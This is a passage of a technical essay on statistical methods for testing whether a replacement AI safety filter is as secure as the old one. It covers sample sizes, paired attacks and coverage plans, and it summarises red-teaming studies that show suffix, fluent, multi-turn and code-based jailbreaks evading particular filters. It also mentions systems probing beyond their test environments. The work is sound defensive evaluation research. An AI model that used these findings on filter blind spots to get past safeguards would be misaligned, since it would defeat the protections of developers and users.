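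A test with a relative margin takes far more attacks when the filters let almost nothing through. If the margin is 1.5 times the old rate and the new filter is exactly as secure as the old one, the tester needs about 1,800 attacks against each filter for an 80% chance of passing when both let through 5%. That rises to about 9,500 at 1% and 95,000 at 0.1%. The precision of a ratio depends on the number of successful attacks, and the tester needs 90 to 95 of them against each filter at each of these rates. If the old filter let nothing through in the test, the ratio can't be calculated. A developer in this position can instead set a fixed ceiling for the new filter's rate, based on the harm a successful attack could do, and test whether the filter stays below it.

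### When no attack succeeds

In the simplest version of such a test, no attacks succeed. Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) worked out what doctors can conclude from a record with no adverse events in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch (1995) explains the reasoning for surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*.

A filter that lets through a share p of attacks blocks n independent attacks in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, which falls as p rises. The upper bound on p is the value at which a perfect record would occur only 5% of the time:

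(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For ten attacks this gives 1 − 0.05^0.1, or 26%. A filter that lets through a quarter of all attacks would still block ten out of ten about once in 18 tests. Solving for n instead gives the number of attacks a filter has to block, without a single failure, to support a given bound:

| Upper bound on the true rate (one-sided 95%) | Attacks, all blocked |
|---|---|
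| 26% | 10 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 |

For large n, the bound is close to 3/n, an approximation that Hanley and Lippman-Hand called the rule of three. Eypasch recommends it for samples above 30. With ten attacks, the rule gives 30%, which is a little too high.

Eypasch applied the rule to published reports on keyhole operations to remove the appendix or gallbladder. None of the reports described a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The true risk could still have been as high as 0.4% or 12%, depending on the report. Eypasch considered it premature or even irresponsible to call keyhole surgery "the method of choice" based on single studies like these.

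*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) retells an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand that resembles replacing a filter. A long-used contrast agent, a substance that makes tissues show up on scans, causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent causes none in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/167, or 1.8%, on the new agent's reaction rate, so it could still cause serious reactions 12 times as often as the old one.

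In the hypothetical test, both filters blocked every attack. Both upper bounds are 26%, but the filters may still differ, since either true rate could be anywhere below its bound. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that people who apply the rule of three to two treatments separately and then compare the results can end up with an incoherent assessment. The team needs an interval for the difference. Newcombe's method, a standard choice, starts from an interval for each filter. With no successes in n attacks, the upper end of each is z² / (n + z²), where z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For n = 10, this is 3.84 / 13.84, or about 28%. The new filter's true rate could be at the top of its interval and the old one's at zero, so the new filter could be about 28 percentage points worse.

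Winkler and colleagues object that the rule of three leaves out everything people knew before the test. They prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts with a prior (a distribution of how plausible each rate was beforehand) and updates it with the results. For the contrast agent, they chose a prior with the old agent's risk as its average and a 95% chance that the new agent's risk was less than five times as high. After 167 patients without a reaction, the 95% upper bound on the new agent's risk was 0.11%, compared with 1.8% under the rule of three.

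A developer whose new filter is a lightly altered copy of the old one could reasonably argue for a prior like that. With ten attacks, however, the result depends almost entirely on the prior. Winkler and colleagues show that even among priors meant to express ignorance, the upper bound after ten trials without an event ranges from practically zero to 23.8%. If a developer combined ten blocked attacks with a confident prior, the result would mostly reflect that confidence and would give an outsider who doubted the new filter little reason to change their mind.

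### How many attacks to run

When some attacks do succeed, the required number follows from the decision rule. The standard error SE measures how much the observed difference varies from one test to another. With n separate attacks on each filter,

SE² = [p_old(1 − p_old) + p_new(1 − p_new)] / n.

The upper end of the confidence interval is 1.96 standard errors above the observed difference, and it has to be below the margin. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors below the margin, the filter would pass only half the time, because the observed difference is as likely to be too high as too low. Another 0.84 standard errors raise the chance of passing to 80%. Statisticians call this chance the test's power. The margin must therefore exceed the true difference by 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, which gives

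n = 2.80² × [p_old(1 − p_old) + p_new(1 − p_new)] / [m − (p_new − p_old)]².

Suppose both filters let through 5% of attacks and the margin is 2 points. Then the test needs n = 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0475) / 0.02², or about 1,860 attacks on each filter. Even then, one in five new filters that are just as secure as the old one would fail the test.

The formula divides by the square of the margin, so halving the margin to 1 point quadruples the sample to about 7,460 attacks per filter. With the 0.2-point margin from the pathogen example, the developer would need about 186,000 attacks per filter if both rates were 5%, and still about 19,500 if both were 0.5%.

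The true difference between the filters matters just as much. If the new filter lets through 4% of attacks, about 750 attacks per filter are enough. If it lets through 6%, which is still within the margin, the developer needs about 8,150 per filter to have the same chance of showing that it is within the margin. A developer that chooses its sample size by assuming the filters are equal will therefore probably fail the test if the new one is slightly worse.

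### Running the same attacks on both filters

The developer can reduce the sample a great deal by running identical attacks on both filters. Suppose the results are as follows, so that each filter still lets through 5% in total:

| | New filter blocks | New filter lets through |
|---|---|---|
| **Old filter blocks** | 93% | 2% |
| **Old filter lets through** | 2% | 3% |

An attack that beats both filters raises both success rates equally, so it cancels out when the tester subtracts one rate from the other. An attack that both filters block adds nothing to either rate. The difference therefore depends only on how many attacks beat one filter but not the other (the discordant pairs, here 4% of the attacks) and on how those attacks split between the two filters. The other 96% only show how rare disagreements are.

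If the filters are equally secure and a share d of the attacks are discordant pairs, the formula becomes

n = 2.80² × d / m².

With d = 4% and a margin of 2 points, this gives about 785 attacks. The tester runs each attack twice, for a total of 1,570 runs, while the test with separate attacks needs about 3,720. The conclusion depends on about 31 discordant pairs. A handful of mistakes in the judge's verdicts could change the result, so it makes sense for a person to read all 31 pairs and check them.

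The paired comparison needs fewer attacks because the two filters tend to fail on the same ones. If their failures were unrelated, 9.5% of attacks would be discordant pairs (2 × 0.05 × 0.95), and the formula would again give about 1,860 attacks. A retrained version of the old filter will probably share many of its weaknesses. A filter that works on a different principle, such as a probe replacing a classifier that reads text, may share few, so the developer should run a small pilot to estimate d before choosing the sample size.

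### Near-copies

All of these formulas apply to independent attacks, but test sets often contain many versions of the same attack. Suppose a tester writes ten variants of each of 100 attack goals, making 1,000 attacks. If a filter recognizes a goal in one wording, it will probably recognize it in another, so the second variant adds less information than the first.

The within-goal correlation ρ measures how similar the results are for variants of the same goal. It is 0 if they are no more alike than results for different goals, and 1 if all variants of a goal always succeed or fail together. With k variants per goal, dividing the number of attacks by 1 + (k − 1)ρ gives the equivalent number of independent attacks. If k is 10 and ρ is 0.5, the 1,000 attacks are equivalent to 1,000 / 5.5, or about 180 independent ones. If a filter blocked them all, applying the rule of three to 1,000 attacks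 would give an upper bound of 0.3% on the attack success rate, but correcting for the correlation gives a more accurate bound of about 1.6%.

Writing more variants of each goal adds little information. With ρ = 0.5, 100 goals can never provide more information than 200 independent attacks, even with a thousand variants of each. Adding goals helps more. With two variants each, 500 goals (1,000 attacks in total) would provide as much information as about 670 independent attacks.

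Repeated answers to the same prompt can also be correlated, so they give less information than the same number of independent answers. In OpenAI's test of safe completions, each model answered about 9,000 prompts four times. If the correlation between answers to a prompt were 0.5, the 36,000 answers would give about as much information as 14,400 independent ones, which is still a large sample. The 0.5 is an assumption, since nobody knows this correlation in advance for most sets of attacks.

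A tester who runs the same attacks on both filters needs to account for correlation between the differences in their results. If a blind spot makes the new filter let through all ten variants of a goal that the old filter blocked, that one flaw produces ten disagreements between the filters. A simple remedy is to calculate the share of attacks each filter blocks for each goal, subtract one share from the other, and treat the 100 differences as the sample.

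### Claiming equality in every category

An overall success rate can hide a serious loss of protection against one category of attack. Suppose one attack in ten uses Welsh, and the new filter lets through 20% of these where the old one let through 5%. If nothing else changes, the overall rate rises by only 1.5 points, which is within a 2-point margin. To rule this out, a developer has to test each category separately, which takes many more attacks.

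Suppose there are ten categories, the two filters are equally secure in all of them, and each test has 80% power. If the tests are independent, the new filter passes all ten with probability 0.8^10, or 11%. A developer that requires a pass in every category would therefore reject about nine out of ten equally secure replacements. It would also be under strong pressure to explain away the one or two failures, or to repeat those tests until the filter passes.

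To have an 80% chance of passing all ten tests, the new filter needs about a 98% chance of passing each one (0.8^(1/10) = 0.978). This raises the 0.84 in the sample-size formula to 2.01 and doubles the sample. With rates of 5% and a margin of 2 points, each filter needs about 3,750 attacks per category, or 37,500 across all ten. If both filters face the same attacks and give different results on 4% of them, the total falls to about 15,800 attacks, each run on both filters.

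The developer doesn't need to make the tests stricter to guard against wrong approvals. A new filter that is worse by the full margin in even one category must still pass that category's test to be approved, and it has only a 2.5% chance of doing so. The extra attacks are needed only to avoid rejecting good filters.

A developer that can't run that many attacks could set a strict margin for the overall rate and a wider one for each category. With a 5-point margin, each category would need about 600 separate attacks on each filter, or 6,000 altogether. This would very probably detect the 15-point loss in Welsh, but the developer could no longer rule out small losses in individual categories.

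### The size of public test sets

Researchers usually work with far fewer attacks. Beyer and colleagues report that common sets of harmful requests contain only 100 to 500 prompts, and that many papers use only part of a set. They cite papers that used 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts, often with little or no explanation of how they were chosen. If 75 of 150 attacks succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. In March 2025, few papers reported such intervals. Beyer and colleagues also found that key results in a 2024 paper by Guan and colleagues on aligning models with safety guidelines would have been inconclusive with public test sets alone.

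The sample-size formulas give the smallest margin that a test set of a given size can support. The table assumes that both filters let through 5% of attacks and that the test has 80% power. The figures for 100 attacks are rough, because the formulas work poorly when few attacks succeed.

| Attacks per filter | Smallest margin, separate attacks | Smallest margin, same attacks, 4% discordant pairs |
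|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.6 points | 5.6 points |
| 500 | 3.9 points | 2.5 points |
| 1,000 | 2.7 points | 1.8 points |
| 2,000 | 1.9 points | 1.3 points |

With 100 prompts, a developer can show that the new filter is not disastrously worse. Even 500 are too few to support a margin of 2 points, and near-copies, which are common in public test sets, reduce the effective number further. Beyer and colleagues describe two widely used sets as highly repetitive in structure, and say that most prompts are short, in English and limited to a single turn of conversation.

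Researchers have practical reasons to use small samples. One well-known automated attack, with its usual settings, requires 256,000 passes through the model for each prompt, and few university groups have the computing power to repeat that thousands of times. Beyer and colleagues acknowledge this constraint and accept that small tests can still offer insights. But they point out that inconsistent subsets shift work to later researchers, who have to rerun every earlier method on their own selection before they can compare anything. Fixed attacks on a filter take much less computation, since the tester writes them once and needs only one answer to each. A company that runs its model for millions of users has the capacity to generate a few thousand more answers.

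### What a larger sample cannot fix

This arithmetic assumes that the tester draws attacks at random from those that people will try against the new filter. No tester can do that, because many of those attacks don't exist yet. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that confidence intervals describe sampling variation but not systematic mismeasurement. Testing more attacks reduces only the sampling variation. Beyer and colleagues likewise expect the true uncertainty about real-world security to be much greater than their intervals suggest, partly because real prompts may differ from those in the test set.

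Easy attacks are especially likely to make a non-inferiority test misleading. If both filters block every attack, Newcombe's interval falls below a margin of 2 points once the sample reaches 189 attacks. The hypothetical team could write 189 obvious attacks in an afternoon, all of which both filters block, and pass the test without trying any disguised requests.

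## Tests on fixed sets of attacks and the choice of attack categories

The team could replace its obvious attacks with difficult ones and still learn very little if the difficult ones all rely on the same weakness. Those attacks would test only whether the filters share that weakness. In an experiment by Alotaibi and Ahmed, two safeguards looked equally secure against one kind of attack but completely different against another.

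They placed seven safeguards, one at a time, around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. They chose a model that refuses few harmful requests by itself because a safeguard's failures can't be studied if nothing gets through. They took 100 harmful requests from a public test set and tried them in three forms. A plain attack states the request without disguise. A suffix attack adds the same string of characters to every request, which an earlier automated search had found. A fluent attack reads as ordinary prose, and another automated search optimized it separately for each request.

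The likelihood filter blocks prompts containing text to which a language model assigns very low probability. The guard model is a separate model trained to recognize harmful requests and responses. The probe reads activations in a middle layer of Vicuna. The perturbation method sends Vicuna several slightly altered copies of each prompt and follows the majority of its responses. The researchers ran each test three times, so each figure below is based on 300 attempts. The other three safeguards, which the table omits, had no measurable effect on fluent attacks.

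| Safeguard | Plain attacks that succeeded | Suffix attacks that succeeded | Fluent attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 32% | 74% |
| Likelihood filter | 7% | 0% | 72% |
| Probe | 3% | 29% | 73% |
| Perturbation method | 3% | 5% | 65% |
| Guard model | 0% | 0% | 3% |

Suppose a developer wants to replace the guard model with the likelihood filter, which takes much less compute to run. A test that uses only suffix attacks would find no difference in how many succeed, since none succeed against either safeguard. The likelihood filter would look slightly better by block rate, the share of prompts that the safeguard itself stops, because it stopped 100% of the suffix prompts and the guard model stopped 98%. But the likelihood filter stopped none of the fluent prompts, while the guard model stopped 96%.

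The hypothetical team would probably have missed this. If its five obvious attacks had been plain requests and its five sophisticated ones had all been suffix attacks, the guard model would have blocked all ten, and the likelihood filter would have had about a 70% chance (0.93^5) of doing the same.

The 300 suffix attempts are also weaker evidence than they look, because the suffix never changes and all three runs used the same 100 prompts. Blocking 300 independent attacks would support an upper bound of 1% on the success rate, but blocking 100 supports a bound of only 3%. Even that bound applies only to this suffix.

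The search that produced the fluent prompts was adapted to each safeguard, so those prompts were not strictly fixed attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran one set of 800 fluent prompts against every safeguard. The likelihood filter blocked none of them and the guard model blocked 786, so the difference remains on identical prompts. The experiment covered only single prompts and two small, old models, and a different kind of search got past the guard model more often. The results are therefore better evidence about how to test filters than about which filter to choose.

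### How the mix of attacks decides the result

A developer usually reports one success rate for a whole test set, and that rate depends on how many attacks of each kind the set contains. The next table applies the measured success rates to hypothetical test sets of suffix and fluent attacks.

| Fluent attacks in the test set | Likelihood filter lets through | Guard model lets through | Difference (points) |
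|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 2% | 1.4% | 0.1% | 1.4 |
| 10% | 7.2% | 0.3% | 6.9 |
| 50% | 36% | 1.5% | 34.5 |
| 100% | 72% | 3% | 69 |

The filters are the same in every row. With a margin of 2 percentage points, the likelihood filter would count as non-inferior if fluent attacks made up less than about 3% of the set.

The mix of attacks can also change which filter looks better. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six filters against ten published attacks. An attack prompt counted as missed if the filter flagged neither the prompt nor the response, or just failed to flag the prompt if the filter doesn't check responses. On GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, the filter InjecGuard missed 52% of prompts from an attack that unfolds over several messages, but none from an attack that uses computer code. GradSafe missed 3% of the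 multi-message prompts and all of the code prompts.

If each attack made up half of the test set, InjecGuard would miss 26% and GradSafe 51.5%. If the multi-message attack made up more than about two-thirds, GradSafe would look better. Neither filter is more secure in general. Two developers who each tested only one of these attacks, but not the same one, would be equally certain of opposite conclusions.

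### Difficult attacks and different attacks

An attack can be hard to produce and still be easy to block. Finding a working suffix takes an automated search that uses a model's internal calculations, but the result looks so unlike normal text that the likelihood filter caught every example. The same filter missed every plain request, even though writing one takes no skill. A tester therefore can't work out which weakness an attack relies on from how "sophisticated" it is, because that word describes the attacker's effort.

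Several elaborate attacks may also be versions of one idea. Timm and colleagues correct for this when they estimate how much an attacker must spend to find a working jailbreak. Their attacks consist of standard building blocks, and the overlap between two attacks is the number of blocks they share divided by the number of different blocks in the pair. Blocks that every attack in the pool uses are not counted. For example, if two attacks have three blocks each and share two, the pair contains four different blocks and the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5.

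If n attacks have equal weight and every pair has overlap ρ, the formula for the effective number of different attacks reduces to

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

This formula has the same form as the correction for near-copies in the last section, but here ρ comes from the attacks' contents instead of their results, so a tester can calculate it before running any attacks. If the hypothetical team's five sophisticated attacks had overlaps of 0.5, they would count as 5 / 3, or about 1.7, different attacks.

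Two attacks can test the same weakness even if they share no blocks. For example, if both are written in ordinary prose, the likelihood filter would probably miss both for that reason. To choose attacks that test different weaknesses, the tester has to consider what each filter inspects as well as count shared blocks.

### Building a coverage plan

Suppose the publisher's old filter blocks questions about the culprit, and the new one searches each answer for the culprit's name. Both stop the exchange "Who did it?" and "The gardener, Tom Pratt." But if the assistant answers "The man who looks after the roses," the new filter finds no name and lets the answer through, while the old one would have blocked the question. The publisher could predict this failure from a description of the two filters, without running any tests.

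To start a coverage plan, the tester lists what each filter inspects, works out which kinds of attack it could miss as a result, and includes those kinds in the test set.

| What the filter inspects | What it could miss | What the test should include |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt only | Harm that appears only in the answer | Innocent-looking prompts that lead to harmful answers |
| The answer only | Answers that are harmful only in light of the prompt | Short or indirect answers |
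| One exchange at a time | Harm spread over a conversation | Long conversations |
| Text only | Content in other media | Images and files |
| The activations of one model | Attacks that affect another model's activations differently | Every category again after a change of model |

The tester does this for both filters and compares the lists. The categories most likely to reveal a loss of security are those in which the old filter checked something that the new one does not check. A developer that chooses categories only from the old filter's known failures will mostly find improvements, because it is testing the new filter only where the old one was weak.

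Alotaibi and Ahmed's results support the last row of the table. They repeated the experiment on Llama 2 7B Chat, which refuses more readily, and retrained the probes for it. The filters that read only the prompt had exactly the same block rates as before. The middle-layer probe's block rate rose from 22% to 93% on suffix attacks and from none to about half on fluent ones. A developer that uses a probe therefore can't assume that its test results still apply after the model changes.

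Even the probe's improvement on fluent attacks was smaller than it looked. In one run it blocked 48 of 100 prompts, but only one of those 48 produced a harmful answer when the researchers attacked the model without any safeguard. A filter can reach a high block rate by stopping attacks that would have failed anyway.

After listing the attack categories, the tester combines them with other conditions that might affect a filter, such as the harm domain, the language, the input medium and the length of the conversation. Each combination is a cell of the plan, for example disguised requests about explosives, written as text in Welsh and sent in a single message. Timm and colleagues recommend that test suites include single messages and longer conversations, several languages, encoded content, media other than text, and situations where the model uses tools. They also recommend testing combinations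 of attack techniques, because these often work better than single techniques.

The number of cells grows quickly. Six attack categories, five harm domains, four languages, three media and two conversation lengths make 720 cells. If each cell needed the 1,860 attacks from the earlier example, the developer would have to run more than 1.3 million attacks on each filter.

The tester can reduce this by choosing cells so that every pair of conditions occurs together at least once. Welsh would then appear with every attack category, every domain, every medium and both lengths, though not with every combination of them. With these numbers, 30 cells are enough. This selection can miss a weakness that needs three conditions together, such as Welsh text in an image during a long conversation, so the tester should also add any cell that looks risky from the comparison of the two filters, even if the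 30 already cover each of its pairs.

### Setting the weights and holding attacks back

The developer also has to decide how much each cell counts towards the overall result. If cell c has weight w_c and success rate p_c, and the weights add up to 1, the overall rate is the sum of w_c × p_c over all cells. Equal weights are often a poor choice because they count a rare combination as much as a common one, such as a plain English request.

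Weights can reflect how often attackers use each kind of attack, how much harm a success would do, or both. The developer should fix the cells and weights before the test, for the same reason it fixes the margin. Anyone who had seen the results for suffix and fluent attacks could choose weights that put the difference between the two filters anywhere from 0 to 69 points.

If the weights are based on records of past attacks, they reflect attacks on the old filter, and the attackers presumably spent more time on the techniques that worked. The weights therefore give extra importance to the old filter's weaknesses and too little to the new filter's, which nobody has yet had a chance to find. If the new filter handles Welsh badly, for example, the share of attacks in Welsh will soon rise above one in ten. A developer should report each cell's result alongside the overall rate so that readers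 can apply other weights.

Public rankings combine results even further. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines four public evaluations with the company's own test of whether refusals hold up against common attack techniques. The index measures how well a model balances refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones, which helps someone choosing between products. But a new filter that refused fewer harmless requests and let through more attacks could get the same score as the old one, and a developer replacing a filter most needs to rule out that trade-off.

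The developer should hold some attacks back from the people who build the new filter, so that they can't train or adjust it on the whole test set. Business Standard reports that Anthropic recommends new and varied test data for safety evaluations, because a model can score well by recognizing questions from its training.

Holding back a random tenth of the attacks is a weak precaution if the rest include near-copies of them, so it is better to hold back some whole categories as well. The developer also needs new attacks if the builders study a filter's failures and then test the new version on the same set, because the old attacks have become training material.

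### Attacks that develop over a conversation

The plan should treat conversation length separately because many tests use only single prompts. In November 2026, news reports on Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* focused on its criticism of such tests and of refusal rates. Both criticisms follow from the definition that opens the paper, in which a safety evaluation measures whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely and how severe that harm would be. A refusal to the first message is not enough to determine this if the user can keep talking.

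In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan quotes the company's explanation that people get harmful information through gradual escalation, so a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth. Refusal rates can also mislead, because a model that refused every question about suicide would score perfectly while failing users who need support. A filter that refuses more often is therefore not necessarily more secure.

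Anthropic's proposed remedy, according to Business Standard, is to have a second model play the user and respond to each answer. The tested model fails if any of its responses is inappropriate. This method is more realistic than a list of prompts, but it makes filters harder to compare. Every turn gives the attacker another try, so both filters need the same limit on turns. Once the filters' responses differ, the simulated user will also send them different messages, so the developer loses much of the benefit of running identical attacks on both.

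Scripted follow-up messages solve this problem because they are the same for both filters. They work less well when the two filters respond in different forms. A message written to follow a partial answer may make no sense after a stock refusal, and the attack then fails because of the script rather than the filter.

Cisco's *proprietary problems* (2026) argues that widely used safety tests understate the risk from persistent attackers because they consist of single prompts. Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 closed models. It sent each model 2,006 single prompts and made a total of 6,986 attacks across 1,456 conversations. Cisco reports that attacks over several turns had some success against every model. In its earlier study of eight open models, such attacks succeeded two to ten times as often as single prompts.

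Each model had about 97 conversations on average. Attacks within the same conversation are probably not independent, so the effective sample size for each model is closer to 97 than to 466, the number of attacks. That is enough to detect the large gaps that Cisco describes. Cisco advises a manual review when the two success rates differ by more than 15 percentage points. The sample is far too small for a developer to rule out a loss of 2 points.

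Longer conversations do not weaken every filter. When Xin and colleagues tested filters on GPT-4-Turbo, three of them (Llama Guard, GradSafe and OpenAI's o3 used as a filter) each missed 4% or less of the multi-message attack. The harmful intent emerged gradually but was still visible by the end. InjecGuard missed more than half of the same attack, which a test of single prompts could not have predicted.

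### A worked case: FAR.AI's test of leading models

In their comparison of leading models, Timm and colleagues show how a tester can cover a very large number of attacks with a manageable sample. They collected techniques from research papers, public code and online forums and turned them into 67 building blocks. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request and can work alone, 21 strengthen an attack, 17 change the form of the content, and six are scripted follow-up messages.

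Each of the 21 strengthening blocks can be present or absent, which alone allows about two million combinations. Including the other blocks and excluding combinations that make no sense brings the total to more than 100 million. The group sampled 1,500 of them, 1,000 of which it drew at random, spread evenly over the 23 main techniques. An experienced red-teamer, someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses, wrote the other 500 and had to keep the same even spread, but could choose the additional blocks that tend to work in practice.

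The 360 attack goals covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. In each domain, half of the 72 goals include an explicit harmful intent, and the other half are technical requests that state no intent but ask for information that is dangerous in itself. A filter that reacts mainly to stated intent could do well on the first half and badly on the second.

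Running every combination on every goal would have taken 540,000 attempts per model, so the group screened them in three stages, separately for each model and domain:

1. Each combination faced eight goals in each domain and advanced if it succeeded on at least four.
2. The survivors faced 24 different goals and advanced if they succeeded on at least 12.
3. The remaining combinations faced all 72 goals. Those that succeeded on at least 75% counted as universal jailbreaks in that domain.

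The first stage took 60,000 attempts per model, a ninth of the full number. Changing the goals in the second stage matters because some combinations pass the first by luck. If results on different goals are independent, a combination that works on 30% of goals has a 19% chance of passing the first stage (at least four out of eight goals) but only a 3% chance of passing the second (at least 12 out of 24). One that works on 75% of goals has a 97% chance of passing the first stage and almost always passes the second.

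The screen is efficient for finding universal jailbreaks, but their number is a crude measure for comparing two similar filters. Suppose an attack works on 80% of goals against the old filter and 70% against the new one. If the cutoff for a universal jailbreak lies between those rates, the count drops from one to zero, even though the attack still works on most goals. This is another reason for a developer to keep the result of every attempt.

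Separating the results by domain was useful when the group compared two versions of Grok, SpaceXAI's model. The expert-written attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, the number was about the same or higher for Grok 4.5, and random search found more universal jailbreaks against it overall. Testing only biology would have led a developer to report a clear improvement, and the total alone would not have shown that biology had improved.

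Ten successes against one version and none against the other would be very unlikely by chance if the ten attacks were independent. But they may share building blocks, so SpaceXAI could have stopped all ten by fixing one weakness. The two versions also differ in more than their filters, so the comparison does not show what caused the change. The testers allowed longer answers from Grok 4.5, but estimate that the earlier limit affected fewer than 0.1% of responses.

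Neither search found a universal jailbreak against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. With no successes in 1,000 random draws, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on the share of combinations that work, which could still be 300,000 in a space of 100 million. The 500 expert-written attacks make such a large number less plausible, but they are not a random sample, so they give no bound of their own. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adjust to the model's responses, and they describe their standard as a minimum that does not guarantee security.

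### Random and expert selection

The two searches differed greatly in how much they found against the weaker models:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-written attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |

Timm and colleagues describe the expert's advantage as roughly tenfold. The expert wrote half as many attacks, so the advantage per attack was larger, about 12-fold for Grok and 26-fold for Gemini.

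Both searches nevertheless found the same weak spots. For each search, the group ranked the ten combinations of these two models and five domains by how often attacks succeeded. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert made attacks on known weaknesses more effective but did not uncover different kinds of weakness.

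That conclusion may depend partly on the design of the test. The expert had to use the same building blocks as the random search and divide the attacks evenly among the same 23 main techniques. Without these restrictions, an expert might have found an attack that none of the blocks could express. The correlation is also based on only ten points and one person's choices.

A random sample gives an estimate of the success rate for a defined set of attacks, with a confidence interval, and nobody can accuse the tester of choosing attacks that favor one filter. But if only one attack in 10,000 works, a random sample of 1,000 will probably contain none that do. An expert is more likely to find them. A developer replacing a filter can use both methods, provided it runs the same attacks on both filters and reports the random and expert sets separately. A combined success rate would depend mostly on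 how many attacks the expert had time to write.

### Tests that leave out the filter

A test can also overstate the danger if it attacks the model alone, because companies usually run the model behind a filter. Xin and colleagues point out that most earlier jailbreak studies tested models this way. They built a set of 417 harmful requests by merging public test sets and removing near-duplicates, and paired each with a harmless request on the same topic. One attack succeeded on 97% of the harmful requests against an unfiltered GPT-4-Turbo, but five of the six filters they tested caught all of its prompts. At least one filter could detect nearly every attack they tried.

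A high published success rate is a poor reason to include an attack in a comparison of filters, because the attack's inventors may have tested it only against the model's own refusals.

Detection by "at least one of six" filters is a generous standard, though, because a company normally runs only one or two. A company that ran only OpenAI's moderation service would have missed 47% of the prompts from the code-based attack on GPT-4-Turbo. Another of the six, PromptGuard, flagged almost every attack, but it also flagged all of the harmless requests, so its detections aren't evidence that it can tell the two apart. The finding doesn't depend on PromptGuard alone, since on the two commercial models in the study, o3 missed at most 6% of the prompts from any attack while flagging 14% of the harmless requests.

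## Baselines and tests of the whole system

A developer comparing two filters also needs to run the test attacks on the model with no filter, to learn how many of them the filters had to stop.

### The model with no filter

In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, plain harmful requests succeeded 7% of the time when Vicuna had no safeguard and between 0% and 7% with each of the seven safeguards. A tester who looked only at these low rates might have credited the likelihood filter with the 93% of requests that failed, although it stopped none of them.

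A test has assay sensitivity if it can detect a difference between two filters when there is one. The term comes from drug trials. If most patients would recover without treatment, a good drug and a useless one both appear to work, and adding a placebo group would expose the problem. A developer can do the equivalent by running the test with the filter switched off, though this requires a secure environment. Ryan reports that tests with safeguards disabled may let a system probe beyond its test environment, and that Anthropic hardened its own environments after incidents.

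Let s be the share of test attacks that succeed with no filter, and q the share of those working attacks that a filter lets through. If the filter never turns a failed attack into a successful one, its attack success rate is s × q, and two filters differ by

s × (q_new − q_old).

Suppose the old filter lets through 5% of working attacks and the new one 20%. Their measured rates would differ by about 1 percentage point on the plain requests, where s is 7%, and by 11 points on the fluent attacks, where s is 74%. Only the first difference is within a 2-point margin. Obvious attacks are a weak test because s is close to zero for them on most current models, so almost any two filters would have rates within the margin.

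One remedy is to try the attacks on the unfiltered model first and keep only those that work. The tester should collect several answers to each attack, because a single answer can mislead. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) gives an example in which the model's most likely answer showed no harm, but its likely alternative answers had a combined 28% probability of becoming harmful. Two models with the same attack success rate can differ greatly in this probability. An attack can also pass the screening by luck, so the tester has to repeat the no-filter run alongside the runs with the two filters.

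Such a selection may leave few attacks. In one comparison in *False Floors* (2026), a study of systems that route requests between models, only ten episodes were informative after the researchers matched them on the model and other settings. The upper bound on the remaining success rate was 30.8%, about what it would be if all ten attacks had been blocked.

The no-filter run must also use the same attacks as the filtered runs. On Llama 2, Alotaibi and Ahmed's fluent attacks succeeded on 15% of goals with no safeguard and on 50% with the perturbation method, but the prompts for each case came from a separate search. When the researchers ran the prompts found by searching against the perturbation method in both cases, the rates were 42% without the safeguard and 53% with it, a difference that chance could explain.

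Running the same prompts with and without a filter also shows whether it blocks attacks that would otherwise succeed. On Llama 2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 shared prompts, yet almost the same attacks succeeded as with no safeguard (the correlation with the unfiltered model was 0.965). A simple statistical check for unusual text blocked only 295 prompts, but many of those would have worked, and its correlation with the unfiltered model was 0.520. A developer who compared only block rates would have chosen the probe, even though it prevented fewer successful attacks.

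If the company's model refuses nearly every attack, the tester can put both filters around a more compliant model. *ACEA* (2026), which describes an arena where automated attackers and defences compete, recommends this because a defence's score on a heavily protected model mostly reflects the model's own refusals. Switching models works best for filters that read only the prompt. A probe's results on one model don't carry over to another, so a developer that uses a probe still has to test it on its own model.

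Outside testers usually can't switch the filter off. They see only the replies, which are sometimes empty because a filter blocked them without notice. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, scores an empty reply as a valid refusal, so its main defence score measures the model and filter together. It also reports a score for the scenarios with at least one visible reply, and a worst-case score that gives no credit for scenarios in which every reply was empty. The gap between these scores shows how much of the apparent security depends on silent blocking.

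### The old filter, measured again

The old filter often has a score from an earlier report, and reusing it would halve the number of filtered runs the developer needs. But the score also depends on the model, the attacks and the judge. Alotaibi and Ahmed's fluent search succeeded on 72% of goals against the likelihood filter on Vicuna, and on 18% against the same kind of filter on Llama 2. A developer that took the first figure from a report and measured the second on a newer model would wrongly credit the new filter with a fourfold drop in attack success.

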